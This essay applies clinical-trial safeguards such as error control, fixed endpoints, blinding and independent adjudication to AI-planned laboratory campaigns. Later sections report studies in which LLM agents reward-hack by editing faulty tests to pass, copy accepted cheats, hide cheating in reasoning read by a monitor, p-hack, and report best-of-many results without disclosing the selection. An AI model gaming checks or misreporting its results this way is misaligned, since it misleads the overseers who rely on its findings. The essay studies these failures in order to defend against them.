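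These boundaries transfer directly when a planner tests one recipe against one baseline and the team has fixed the maximum number of copies. They don't work if the planner can keep adding copies until the result looks good, because calculating the thresholds requires knowing the maximum. They also don't correct for the added chance of a false finding each time the campaign tests a new candidate.

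### Thousands of questions at once

Suppose a planner tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and each test has 80% power at the 5% level. It will find 80 of the 100 true effects, but it will also declare 495 of the 9,900 false hypotheses (5%) to be true. About 86% of its 575 discoveries will be wrong, even though every test met the conventional standard.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to fall below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. But if the true effects are all the same size and the errors follow a normal distribution, power drops from 80% to about 4%, and the planner finds about four of the 100 true effects. Getting back to 80% power would take 3.7 times as much data for every hypothesis.

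Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected share of declared findings that are false instead of the chance of declaring any false finding. The standard method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10,000, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The planner declares every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. In this example, it declares about twelve findings, typically eleven true and at most one false.

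| Rule | True effects found, of 100 | Expected false findings |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 in each test | 80 | 495 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4 | 0.05 |
| False discovery rate, 5% | 11 | 0.6 |
| False discovery rate, 20% | 28 | 7 |
| Online false discovery rate (LOND), 5% | 6 or 7 | 0.2 |

The last row is for decisions made one at a time. The Benjamini–Hochberg method can't be applied until all the p-values are in, but a planner uses the results of round 1 to choose what to test in round 2. In *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026) cite AI agents that generate and test hypotheses in a stream as one reason for developing online methods. In the LOND family of methods, the team divides the error budget among the hypotheses beforehand, and the threshold for each new hypothesis is its share of the budget multiplied by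 one more than the number of discoveries so far. With 10,000 equal shares, the first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's. It doubles after one discovery and triples after two. The method finds fewer true effects than Benjamini–Hochberg because an early hypothesis that narrowly failed can't be accepted later.

The team can use equal shares only if it knows how many hypotheses it will test. In an open search, the shares have to shrink as the campaign goes on, so a hypothesis generated late must meet a stricter threshold than it would have early on. This is strange for a scientific method, but some such restriction is unavoidable when the number of tests has no limit.

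Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built one of these methods, LORD, into software for AI research systems. In LORD, each test uses up part of an allowance for errors, and each discovery restores some of it, which helps most in the tests soon afterwards. In an illustrative run, the first significance threshold was 0.00027. A discovery raised the second to 0.00247, but a p-value of 0.048, which would have passed at the usual 5%, still did not pass.

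Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true. With a fixed 5% threshold, 41% of the discoveries were false and the power was 64%. LORD cut the false share to 1.1%, but the power fell to 29%. It lost about 70 of 128 true findings while avoiding about 90 false ones. The 1.1% is well below the 5% target for that share, so LORD was stricter than required in this simulation.

No correction for multiple testing helps if the p-values are wrong. Sargsyan's software originally compared machine learning models with a common test that treats overlapping portions of the same data as independent. When there was no real difference between models, the test gave a false positive 37% of the time, at a nominal rate of 5%. In a case study, it produced three "discoveries" with p-values below 0.0001. A valid test on separate data produced none, although with such small samples it could have missed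 a modest real effect.

The planner picks each hypothesis after seeing the results of the last one, so if it keeps testing on the same held-out data, it gradually fits its hypotheses to the quirks of those data. Sargsyan therefore gives every hypothesis its own slice, which leaves each of 100 hypotheses with 1% of the pool. A physical laboratory is less exposed to this problem because each round produces new measurements. But LORD's guarantee assumes independent tests, and laboratory tests share materials, so a poor batch of lysate can affect hundreds of recipes at once. Methods that hold under any pattern of dependence suit a laboratory better, and Xu and colleagues have improved such methods to make more discoveries under the same guarantee.

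### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even a true finding is likely to be exaggerated. If two arms are equally good, the one that does better in the data will look better than it really is by an average of 0.56 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an arm's average. In the blood-pressure trial, with 100 patients per arm and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the standard error is 1 mmHg, so the winning dose would look about 0.5 mmHg too good. Adding another 100 patients to that arm would halve the bias in its final average. Statisticians can correct for a bias this small, and many would not worry about it.

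Among 10,000 equally good candidates, the best one looks 3.85 standard errors better than it is. Among the 28,000 in the GPT-5 campaign, the exaggeration would be about 4.1 standard errors. Copies of a recipe typically varied by 17%, and each recipe had four copies, so the standard error was about 8.5%. If every recipe had been the same, the best would still have appeared about 35% better than the rest. The recipes did differ, so the real exaggeration was probably smaller, though errors that affect a whole plate would increase it.

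Stricter thresholds exaggerate effects more. In the 10,000-hypothesis example, the true effects that pass at the 5% level look about 12% too large on average. The few that pass Bonferroni look about 77% too large, because they pass only when chance greatly inflates the estimate. Trials that stop early for success have the same problem. In its edition of the E20 draft, FDA warns that such trials stop preferentially when the data are extreme, which may bias the estimated effect. A campaign that reports "40% cheaper" therefore needs an accurate effect estimate as well as control of false findings.

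### E-values and the freedom to stop or continue

Group sequential boundaries need a schedule, and a planner that decides after each result whether to run another test may not have one. E-values don't need a schedule. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is true. It can be thought of as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, however they choose the next bet or when to stop. The chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is then at most one in ten, so doing it is evidence against the null.

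Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used this idea in POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper. POPPER takes a broad claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system). One language-model agent proposes a narrower statement that can be tested, and another writes code to test it on existing datasets and obtain a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value with the formula

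e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1.

If the null is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this e-value averages exactly 1. With κ = 0.5 the formula becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the evidence unchanged, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. POPPER multiplies the e-values of successive tests and accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted Type I error. At α = 0.1 the product has to reach 10. Flexibility therefore requires stronger evidence from a single test, which would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less, but two tests with p-values of 0.025 each would also be enough.

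Huang and colleagues publish the four tests that POPPER designed for ZAP70. The first had a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5, so κ must have been 0.5. With that value, readers can recalculate the rest of the table.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product if the failed test is left out | Product if it counts as p = 1 | Published product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
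| 2. Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3. Variants that change ZAP70 activity | none | none | 2.67 | 1.33 | none |
| 4. Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 61.5 | 30.7 | 30.78 |

The third test failed to produce a p-value. According to the paper's description, POPPER simply records a failed test and moves on, which would give a final product of 61.5. The published figure of 30.78 is half that. It fits only if the failed test entered the product as 0.5, as though its p-value had been 1. (The small remaining difference comes from rounding.)

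Both products are above 10, so the verdict on ZAP70 is the same either way, but counting the failure is the safer rule. With κ = 0.5, no p-value can give an e-value below 0.5, so counting a failed test as 0.5 can only understate the evidence. Leaving failures out is harmless if tests fail for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a missing file. But if an agent is more likely to give up on an analysis that is going badly, leaving failures out removes unfavorable results from the product, and the guarantee no longer holds.

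### What POPPER has to assume

The mathematics guarantees the error rate under three assumptions. The most demanding is that if the main claim is false, the null hypothesis of every narrower test must be true. The second ZAP70 test probably breaks this assumption. T cells make interleukin-2 and also use ZAP70, so a tissue with many T cells will tend to show more activity in both sets of genes, whether or not ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. Without this test, and with the failed test counted as in the published figure, the product would be 5.8 and POPPER would not have accepted the claim. ZAP70 does help to switch on interleukin-2 production, so POPPER reached the right answer, but with partly unsound evidence.

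POPPER must also choose each test without having seen the data it will use, so its design agent sees only the names and descriptions of a dataset's columns. Huang and colleagues also assume that the language model's training was independent of the data. This is doubtful for well-known public databases, since the model may have read papers about them. A laboratory that makes new measurements meets this condition much more easily.

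The remaining assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on results already observed. POPPER satisfies it by stopping when the product reaches the threshold or the budget of tests runs out. A user who ran POPPER five times on the same claim and reported only the one success would violate this assumption.

A second language model rates how strongly each proposed test bears on the claim, which is meant to enforce the first assumption. It rated 85% of proposals as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%. The check is worth having, since the Type I error on the interleukin-2 claims rose from 8.2% to 34% when Huang and colleagues removed it. But it makes the e-value theorem's guarantee depend on a language model's judgment about biology, and the theorem provides no measure of how good that judgment is.

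### POPPER's record

Huang and colleagues measured Type I error by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which destroys any real relationship, and counting how often POPPER still accepted a claim. With a target of 10%, the rates were 10.3% on a mixed collection of claims from six fields, 8.2% on the interleukin-2 claims and 8.5% on claims about another immune protein, interferon-gamma. Power was 64%, 58% and 59%, respectively. When they used Ronald Fisher's classical method to combine the same kind of p-values, power rose to between 65% and 80%, but the error rates rose to between 17% and 31%.

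These are good results, but the error rate is probably higher on real data, where a false claim may sit among many misleading correlations like the one between ZAP70 and T cells. Shuffling removes those correlations. The results also depend heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the main tests, POPPER wrongly accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims. Much stronger models exist now and may do better, but the formula for combining e-values was the same with both models and did not correct for bad p-values.

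Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also each tried to validate two interleukin-2 claims from the same data. Their error rate and power were close to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The comparison of accuracy is weak because only nine of the 18 claims were false. Someone with a true error rate of 10% would have a 39% chance of making no errors on nine false claims.

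POPPER also controls the error for one claim at a time. If it tested the 10,000 hypotheses from the earlier example at α = 0.1 with 60% power, it would accept 60 true claims and up to 990 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method that works with e-values. Under that method, declaring 60 findings out of 10,000 at a false discovery rate of 10% would require an e-value of at least 1,667 for each. The published product for ZAP70 is 30.78, which would be far too low. A team that uses POPPER to screen ideas therefore has to count every idea it tests, including those it rejects.

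### When a false lead costs one more experiment

A 5% error rate is an odd target for a search if the next step is another cheap experiment. A drug regulator that approves a useless drug may expose thousands of patients to it for years, whereas a planner that wrongly selects a recipe wastes a few wells. In the 10,000-hypothesis example, using the Bonferroni correction during the search avoids 495 wasted follow-ups but misses 76 of the 80 true effects that the ordinary threshold would find.

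Retesting every lead works far better. Suppose the team retests all 575 leads from the 5% screen with four times as much data for each, applying Bonferroni only to those 575. It will confirm about 76 of the 80 true effects among them, with less than a 5% chance of confirming anything false. The follow-up adds 2,300 units of work to the original 10,000. If the team had instead spread all 12,300 units evenly over the original hypotheses and applied Bonferroni once, it would have found about seven true effects.

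So the objection to trial-level error control is right about the search, as long as somebody does the follow-up and can afford it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The 5% screen requires about seven follow-ups for each true effect. That's trivial for recipes in 20-microlitre drops, but seven mouse studies of six months each could use up a laboratory's whole budget. Unlike a fixed 5% threshold, the false discovery rate gives the share of follow-up work that will be wasted, so a team can set it according to what follow-up costs.

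False findings also do more harm when the planner bases later experiments on them. If a round of experiments relies on three earlier conclusions and each has an independent 20% chance of being false, the chance that all three are right is about half. A long-horizon planner may base several rounds on one early finding, so it should confirm that finding sooner than a greedy planner would need to.

Sometimes no further experiment follows. An agent can produce a finding from an existing dataset in minutes, and there may be no second dataset to check it on. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that a significant result on one dataset is not verification, because nobody has run or published the analyses that might have refuted it. They propose that agents should focus on looking for ways a claim could fail. This is sensible, but searching the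 same data for refutations can't remove the effect of chance on those data. Without a second dataset, strict error control during the search for findings may be the only statistical protection.

### Search first, then a confirmatory run

The confirmatory run is probably the trial safeguard that transfers best. Someone fixes a small number of candidates and then collects new data on them, so the luck that helped a candidate win does not carry over. This works whether the search considered two doses or 28,000 recipes, whether or not anyone listed them beforehand, and whether or not the planner had good reasons for its choices. The step can take years in drug development, but it can take a day or two in a campaign like the one at Ginkgo.

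Smith and colleagues did much of this. To choose recipes for the re-tests after round 4, they grouped the best ones by similarity, picked from different groups to avoid near-copies, and narrowed the selection by cost per gram. They gave the planner the 96-well results, so those results became part of the search. They do not mention giving it the tube results, so the tubes seem to have served as a test that the planner could not tune its recipes to.

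The tube reactions were new, with four copies of each recipe, so chance errors in the original wells did not affect them. All six published recipes yielded between 2.75 and 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39 for the older Olsen recipe, and luck in individual tubes is unlikely to explain six gains out of six. The headline figure of $422 per gram may still partly reflect luck, because it is the best of the six. The average is $443, a saving of about 37% instead of 40%. The main text does not give the number of recipes that staff tried in tubes. If that number was much larger than six, the average also somewhat overstates the saving.

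The search and the re-test shared other sources of error. Ginkgo prepared the lysate for both, and both used its DNA template, which an outside supplier made in bulk. Staff moved the finished reactions from tubes into 384-well plates and measured their fluorescence against protein standards that Ginkgo had made. If those standards made every yield look 10% too high, the true cost would be about $465, and running more than four replicates would not correct the error. Running the Olsen recipe alongside would have cancelled most of that error.

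Changing the vessel showed that the recipes work under conditions quite different from those of the search, which a simple repeat could not have shown. But it also changed what was being tested. The recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield of the six in both kinds of plate, so the tube results can't be used to estimate how much selection had inflated the original results. A repeat in fresh 384-well plates would measure this inflation, and a repeat in another laboratory, with its own lysate and standards, would address most of the shared errors.

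The tubes are enough to support the claim that the planner found some good recipes, but they are not quite independent enough to establish the exact size of the saving. A company deciding whether to build a factory around the $422 recipe would want results from the second laboratory.

### How often AI research systems report false findings

Several papers from 2026 suggest, by different measures, that AI research systems often report unreliable results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed an integrity check by a language model. The pass rate depends on the judge, since a second model passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. Of the claims without proper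 support, about four in five used numbers that existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

These are faults in reporting, and a paper can attach a number to the wrong run and still reach a true conclusion. InnovationEval, a case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, is closer to the statistical problem. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluator removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement was left. The submitted results had benefited from the same winner's luck as the best of the 28,000 recipes, but here there was no confirmatory run to remove it.

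There is also evidence that AI research systems p-hack, meaning they adjust an analysis until it reaches significance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites two studies that found such systems doing this frequently and without human direction. Huang and colleagues saw no sign of it in 128 failed POPPER runs. POPPER's restrictions on what the design agent can see may explain part of the difference. However, a language model did most of the sorting of those failures, and p-hacking could also occur in runs that did not fail.

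A significant result can also come with a wrong explanation. *Position* (2026) describes simulated discovery tasks in which three of five agents working on open-ended problems defended physically incorrect accounts of the mechanism, though five agents are too few to estimate a rate. P-Bench, a benchmark described in *Fisher-R1* (2026), evaluates agents more systematically by comparing their choice of test, p-value and final decision with a reference analysis of real scientific data. This comparison can show whether an agent carries out a single test properly, but not how many of a whole campaign's findings are false.

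None of these papers reports how often the planner announces an improvement when there isn't one, which is the figure a reviewer of a campaign would most want. A laboratory could measure this by replacing one in every hundred of the planner's recipes with the baseline recipe, without telling the planner, and counting how often it reports that one of these is better. In a campaign of 28,000 recipes, that would give 280 tests of the planner's judgement for 1% of the laboratory work. Staff would have to correct the planner's data before the next round so that it didn't attribute the baseline's results to the recipes that were replaced.

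## Fixed endpoints and independent judgement of results

Error control limits how often a chance result is mistaken for a real effect, but it assumes that the campaign measures the right thing and that whoever interprets the measurements has no stake in the answer. Clinical trials protect the first assumption by choosing an endpoint carefully and fixing it, and the second by keeping people with a stake in the outcome away from the results. An AI planner needs the results to plan, so the safeguards for independent judgement need more adaptation than those for endpoints.

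### Why a trial fixes its endpoint

A trial's primary endpoint is the outcome that decides whether the treatment worked, and the sponsor uses it to calculate how many patients to enrol. If a company could measure ten unrelated outcomes and pick the best one afterwards, a useless drug would have a 40% chance of passing an unadjusted 5% test on at least one of them. Naming the outcome isn't enough to prevent this, because "blood pressure" could mean the upper (systolic) or lower reading, at the clinic or at home, after one month or six. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that specifies the reading, the setting and the time: the average change in daytime systolic pressure, measured by a monitor that the patient wears, two months after randomisation.

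A fixed endpoint can still be the wrong one. People take blood pressure tablets to avoid strokes and heart attacks, and the reading itself doesn't affect how they feel. Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, a substitute expected to predict the outcome patients care about, which Manyara and colleagues call the target outcome. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and how strictly the term is defined.

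Blood pressure is one of the best surrogate endpoints. Ellenberg (*Surrogate endpoints*, 1993) points out that several trials had shown that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks, so a new drug for high blood pressure only has to lower it. Other surrogates seemed just as sensible before anyone tested them.

### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors with abnormal heart rhythms are more likely to die than those without, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden deaths. Enrolment began in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly, and the trial randomised only patients whose extra beats, the surrogate for the risk of sudden death, responded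 to them.

In April 1989 the trial stopped two of its three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
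| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3% of the patients on the drugs and 3.5% of those on placebo. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when that part also ended early because of excess deaths.

Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so the harm could not be seen in non-fatal events. The report could not explain how the drugs killed people. If CAST had used extra beats as its endpoint, the drugs would have passed. The trial detected the harm because its endpoint was sudden cardiac death and it had a placebo group for comparison.

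Surrogate measures have failed to predict patients' outcomes in trials other than CAST. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a drug for severe sepsis that resolved more patients' shock within 72 hours but also raised mortality. Ellenberg describes the opposite case. Interferon gamma protected patients with an immune disorder from serious infections without changing the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain the benefit, so a trial judged by those markers would have rejected a good drug.

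Ellenberg also warns that a surrogate endpoint that works for one class of treatments may fail for another class with a different mechanism. This is a particular risk for a campaign that invents its own candidates.

### Who may see what in a trial

Without blinding, a doctor might take a second reading whenever a patient on the new drug had a high one, and keep the lower of the two. The FDA text on E20 raises a similar concern about interim results for the whole trial. If doctors and patients learn that the interim effect looks small, doctors may stop enrolling patients and patients may stop taking their tablets, even though the interim estimate is unreliable. The draft calls such effects "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for", so it relies on preventing them rather than correcting for them statistically.

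The E20 draft therefore recommends hiding interim results from participants, investigators and the sponsor, even when the groups are labelled only as A and B. Someone must see the results for the trial to adapt, so the draft gives access to the monitoring committee and a separate group of statisticians who prepare its reports. The sponsor should normally be able to carry out the committee's recommendation without learning the results behind it.

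Even the recommendation can leak information. If a formula sets the new number of patients from the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new number can calculate the effect. One of E20's remedies is to allow only a few possible sample sizes, so that many different interim results lead to the same size.

Some endpoints also need interpretation. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a tumour has shrunk, and the one treating the patient may hope that it has. Trials therefore use independent adjudication, in which people outside the treating team judge the outcome, ideally without knowing which treatment the patient received. In one example from Manyara and colleagues, an independent central review applies standard criteria to the scans. Death from any cause needs far less adjudication. In CAST, somebody had to decide which deaths were due to arrhythmia, but those decisions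 did not affect the total deaths of 63 and 26.

### What a long search does to a proxy

The GPT-5 campaign used several surrogates. The glow in a well stood for the amount of protein, the yield in a tiny plate well stood for the yield in a tube, and the test protein stood for other proteins that a customer might want. The last two surrogates were only partly reliable, since the cheapest recipe in tubes did relatively poorly in plates and the team could not detect some of the other proteins.

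A proxy is much more likely to pick a false winner in a large search than in a trial. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 contains something that glows by itself, and so outscores every recipe without it. A comparison of two recipes would include one of these about 0.2% of the time. A campaign of 28,000 would include about 28, and they would take the top places. A confirmatory run on the same instrument would correct for a lucky score but not for this error, because these recipes would glow just as brightly the second time. A planner that learns from the scores would then propose more recipes like them.

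The same thing happens, less severely, without such outliers. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.7 and both follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two candidates on the proxy averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 0.39 on the true value. For the best of 28,000, the figures are about 4.1 and 2.9. The search still finds a good candidate, but the proxy overstates its true value by more than a standard deviation.

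Ellenberg's warning about new mechanisms applies each time the search moves to new conditions. When Ginkgo added reagents that GPT-5 had proposed, each one could have made the glow a less reliable measure of the amount of protein. A laboratory can guard against this with fairly little extra work by using a second method to measure protein in a few recipes with each new reagent before it trusts the fast assay on thousands.

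Such a check may show that the score needs to change. In a confirmatory trial, changing the endpoint after seeing results looks like an attempt to rescue a failed drug. In a search, it may be the only sensible response, since a team that discovers self-glowing recipes should stop rewarding them. But the team could also gradually adopt whichever score makes the campaign look best. Cost per gram is vulnerable because half of it comes from a price list, so a planner that could edit the list could lower the cost without running an experiment. When a team revises its score, it should keep the old one, rescore all earlier candidates under the new one, and leave the endpoint for the confirmatory run unchanged. The planner can propose a revision, but someone else should decide whether to adopt it.

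Some rounds have no score to fix in advance, because a long-horizon planner runs them to gather information rather than to find a good recipe. Similarly, E20 recognises that sponsors run exploratory trials partly to find out which endpoint to use later. The team could judge such a round by whether the planner's predictions improve. Before the round, staff would choose 50 recipes that the planner had not proposed, and the planner would predict their yields. It would predict them again after the round, and the laboratory would then make the recipes to check both sets of predictions. Staff would have to choose the recipes, because the planner could pick ones whose yields are easy to predict.

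### A planner has to see the results

The barrier around interim data can't apply to the planner, which has to use the results so far to choose the next experiments. In trial terms, the planner does part of the monitoring committee's work, because it sees all the results and recommends what to do next. Its instructions also give it a goal to reach, and it does the sponsor's work of designing the study, which E20 keeps separate from the committee's work.

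Some of E20's reasons for the barrier do not apply in a laboratory, since disappointing results can't make a recipe drop out or a robot pipette less carefully. E20 also relaxes the barrier for exploratory trials. Choosing a dose to take forward may require advice from several of the sponsor's departments, so the draft lets sponsors weigh that involvement against the risk to the trial's integrity. Most of an AI-planned campaign is exploration of this kind, so letting the planner see every result during the search does not depart far from medical practice.

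The concern about biased assessment still applies to AI-planned campaigns. Whoever wants a candidate to succeed shouldn't decide whether it has. A campaign involves planning experiments, taking measurements, interpreting them and declaring success, and a planner can plan the experiments without controlling the other three jobs.

### The A-Lab dispute

A dispute over a robotic laboratory shows why the third job matters. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating ingredients. Its software plans the recipes and interprets the outcomes. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71%.

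The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which an instrument shines X-rays at the powder and records a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software then adjusts a model of the expected structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one, a procedure called refinement. However, different structures can produce very similar patterns. For example, two metals may occupy separate, regular positions in an ordered compound but share the same positions at random in a disordered one. If the software tests only the ordered structure, it may accept a match even though the disordered structure fits the measured pattern equally well.

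The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-analysed the results. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) reports that the re-analysis found none of the compounds to be truly new, and that Palgrave's posts on X spread the criticism. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a research roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, states more specifically that many of the compounds were ordered versions of known disordered materials, and that the automated refinement fell below the standard a human expert would accept.

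In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after re-analysing the diffraction patterns by hand. Reviewers had assessed the new analysis, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. The correction removed one further compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. It also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

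The correction and the criticism partly address different questions, namely whether the robots made the intended compound and whether that compound was new. The re-analysis indicates that they usually did make it, but the original claim of novelty was not upheld. The team that made the original claim re-analysed the same diffraction patterns, and outside reviewers checked the re-analysis. A different kind of measurement would be stronger evidence that the robots made the intended compound, particularly in the four doubtful cases.

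The weak point was the inference from measurements to claims. As Ferreira da Silva and colleagues observe, none of the errors required a fault in the robotics.

| Job | Confirmatory trial | GPT-5 campaign | A-Lab, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to do next | Monitoring committee recommends, within the protocol | GPT-5 | Software |
| Measuring | Blinded investigators | Robots, under protocols written by staff | Robots |
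| Interpreting | Independent statisticians and adjudicators | GPT-5 during the search, with staff | Software |
| Declaring success | Regulator | The companies' own researchers | The laboratory's own researchers, relying on the software |

Neither laboratory had an outside judge in the last row. But the GPT-5 campaign's endpoint was simpler to read, and staff ran the decisive tube tests themselves.

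### Agents that game the test

The A-Lab's software made mistakes, but nothing suggests that it was trying to cheat on a test. Language-model agents sometimes do try to pass tests by illegitimate means, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this behaviour starts and spreads in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

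Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test required.

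When they worked alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

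When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid instead presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it. A single planner that reads its own history from round to round is in much the same position.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record had shown them a method that passed the test, even though the reviewer had rejected it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Honest warnings worked better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours,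 and no submission carried a label. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds if honest agents kept quiet and 12% if they posted warnings.

The 94% applies to only one model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Choosing a better-behaved model therefore helps, but it may not be a dependable protection. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the version and the setting. Switching to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes (39% against 32%).

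All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating on a laboratory assay is harder than cheating on a test file, because the planner has to find a physical trick instead of typing in the expected answer. But a planner that also analyses its own data could cheat at rates closer to those Vaid found, since discarding an inconvenient control is as easy as editing code. The experiments are also a good reason not to tell a planner exactly which measurement will decide success, if it can do its job without knowing.

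### Judges the planner does not control

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The laboratory equivalent is an assay whose results the planner never sees. In the GPT-5 campaign, the tube tests seem to have worked this way. They required few resources because staff ran them on only a small selection of recipes.

The hidden assay also has to use a different method from the one whose results the planner sees. A secret second fluorescence reading would stop the planner from tuning recipes to the quirks of particular wells, but a recipe with a glowing ingredient would still pass. A gel, which separates proteins by size and stains them, would show that a glowing well contained hardly any protein. For the A-Lab's powders, the equivalent would be a technique other than diffraction.

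A hidden assay also becomes less secret each time the planner receives its results. If the assay returns a pass or fail on each of ten recipes after each of six rounds, the planner receives 60 answers that it can learn from. E20 limits leaks by letting many different results lead to the same visible decision, and this approach transfers well here. After each round, staff could tell the planner only whether at least half of the recipes had passed, which would reduce the 60 answers to six. The planner would lose some useful guidance, so a team might prefer to give full feedback from one assay and reserve another for the end. The team should also keep the final verdicts out of any later training of the model. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept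 cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

Independent adjudication transfers too, and blinding the adjudicator is easier than in medicine. Staff can barcode samples and mix the planner's claimed successes with failed products and known materials. If the adjudicator calls a known material new, this exposes a problem before publication. The adjudicator must also be free to return no verdict, as happened for four compounds in the A-Lab correction. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an AI agent for refining diffraction data whose scoring rewards credible fits and flags cases outside its scope, instead of forcing a match.

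Human experts reading raw measurements would probably have caught the A-Lab's errors earlier. They could read 41 diffraction patterns in a reasonable time, but not the fluorescence data from 28,000 recipes. For a large campaign, they could read all the data behind the top candidates, where artefacts are concentrated, and a random sample of the rest. If an artefact affects 5% of the readings, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected reading. It is less certain that the reader would recognise it. Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry that scientists who train in automated laboratories won't gain the practical experience to know when to doubt a result. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, since people wrote and approved the original A-Lab paper.

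### When two AI systems make the same mistake

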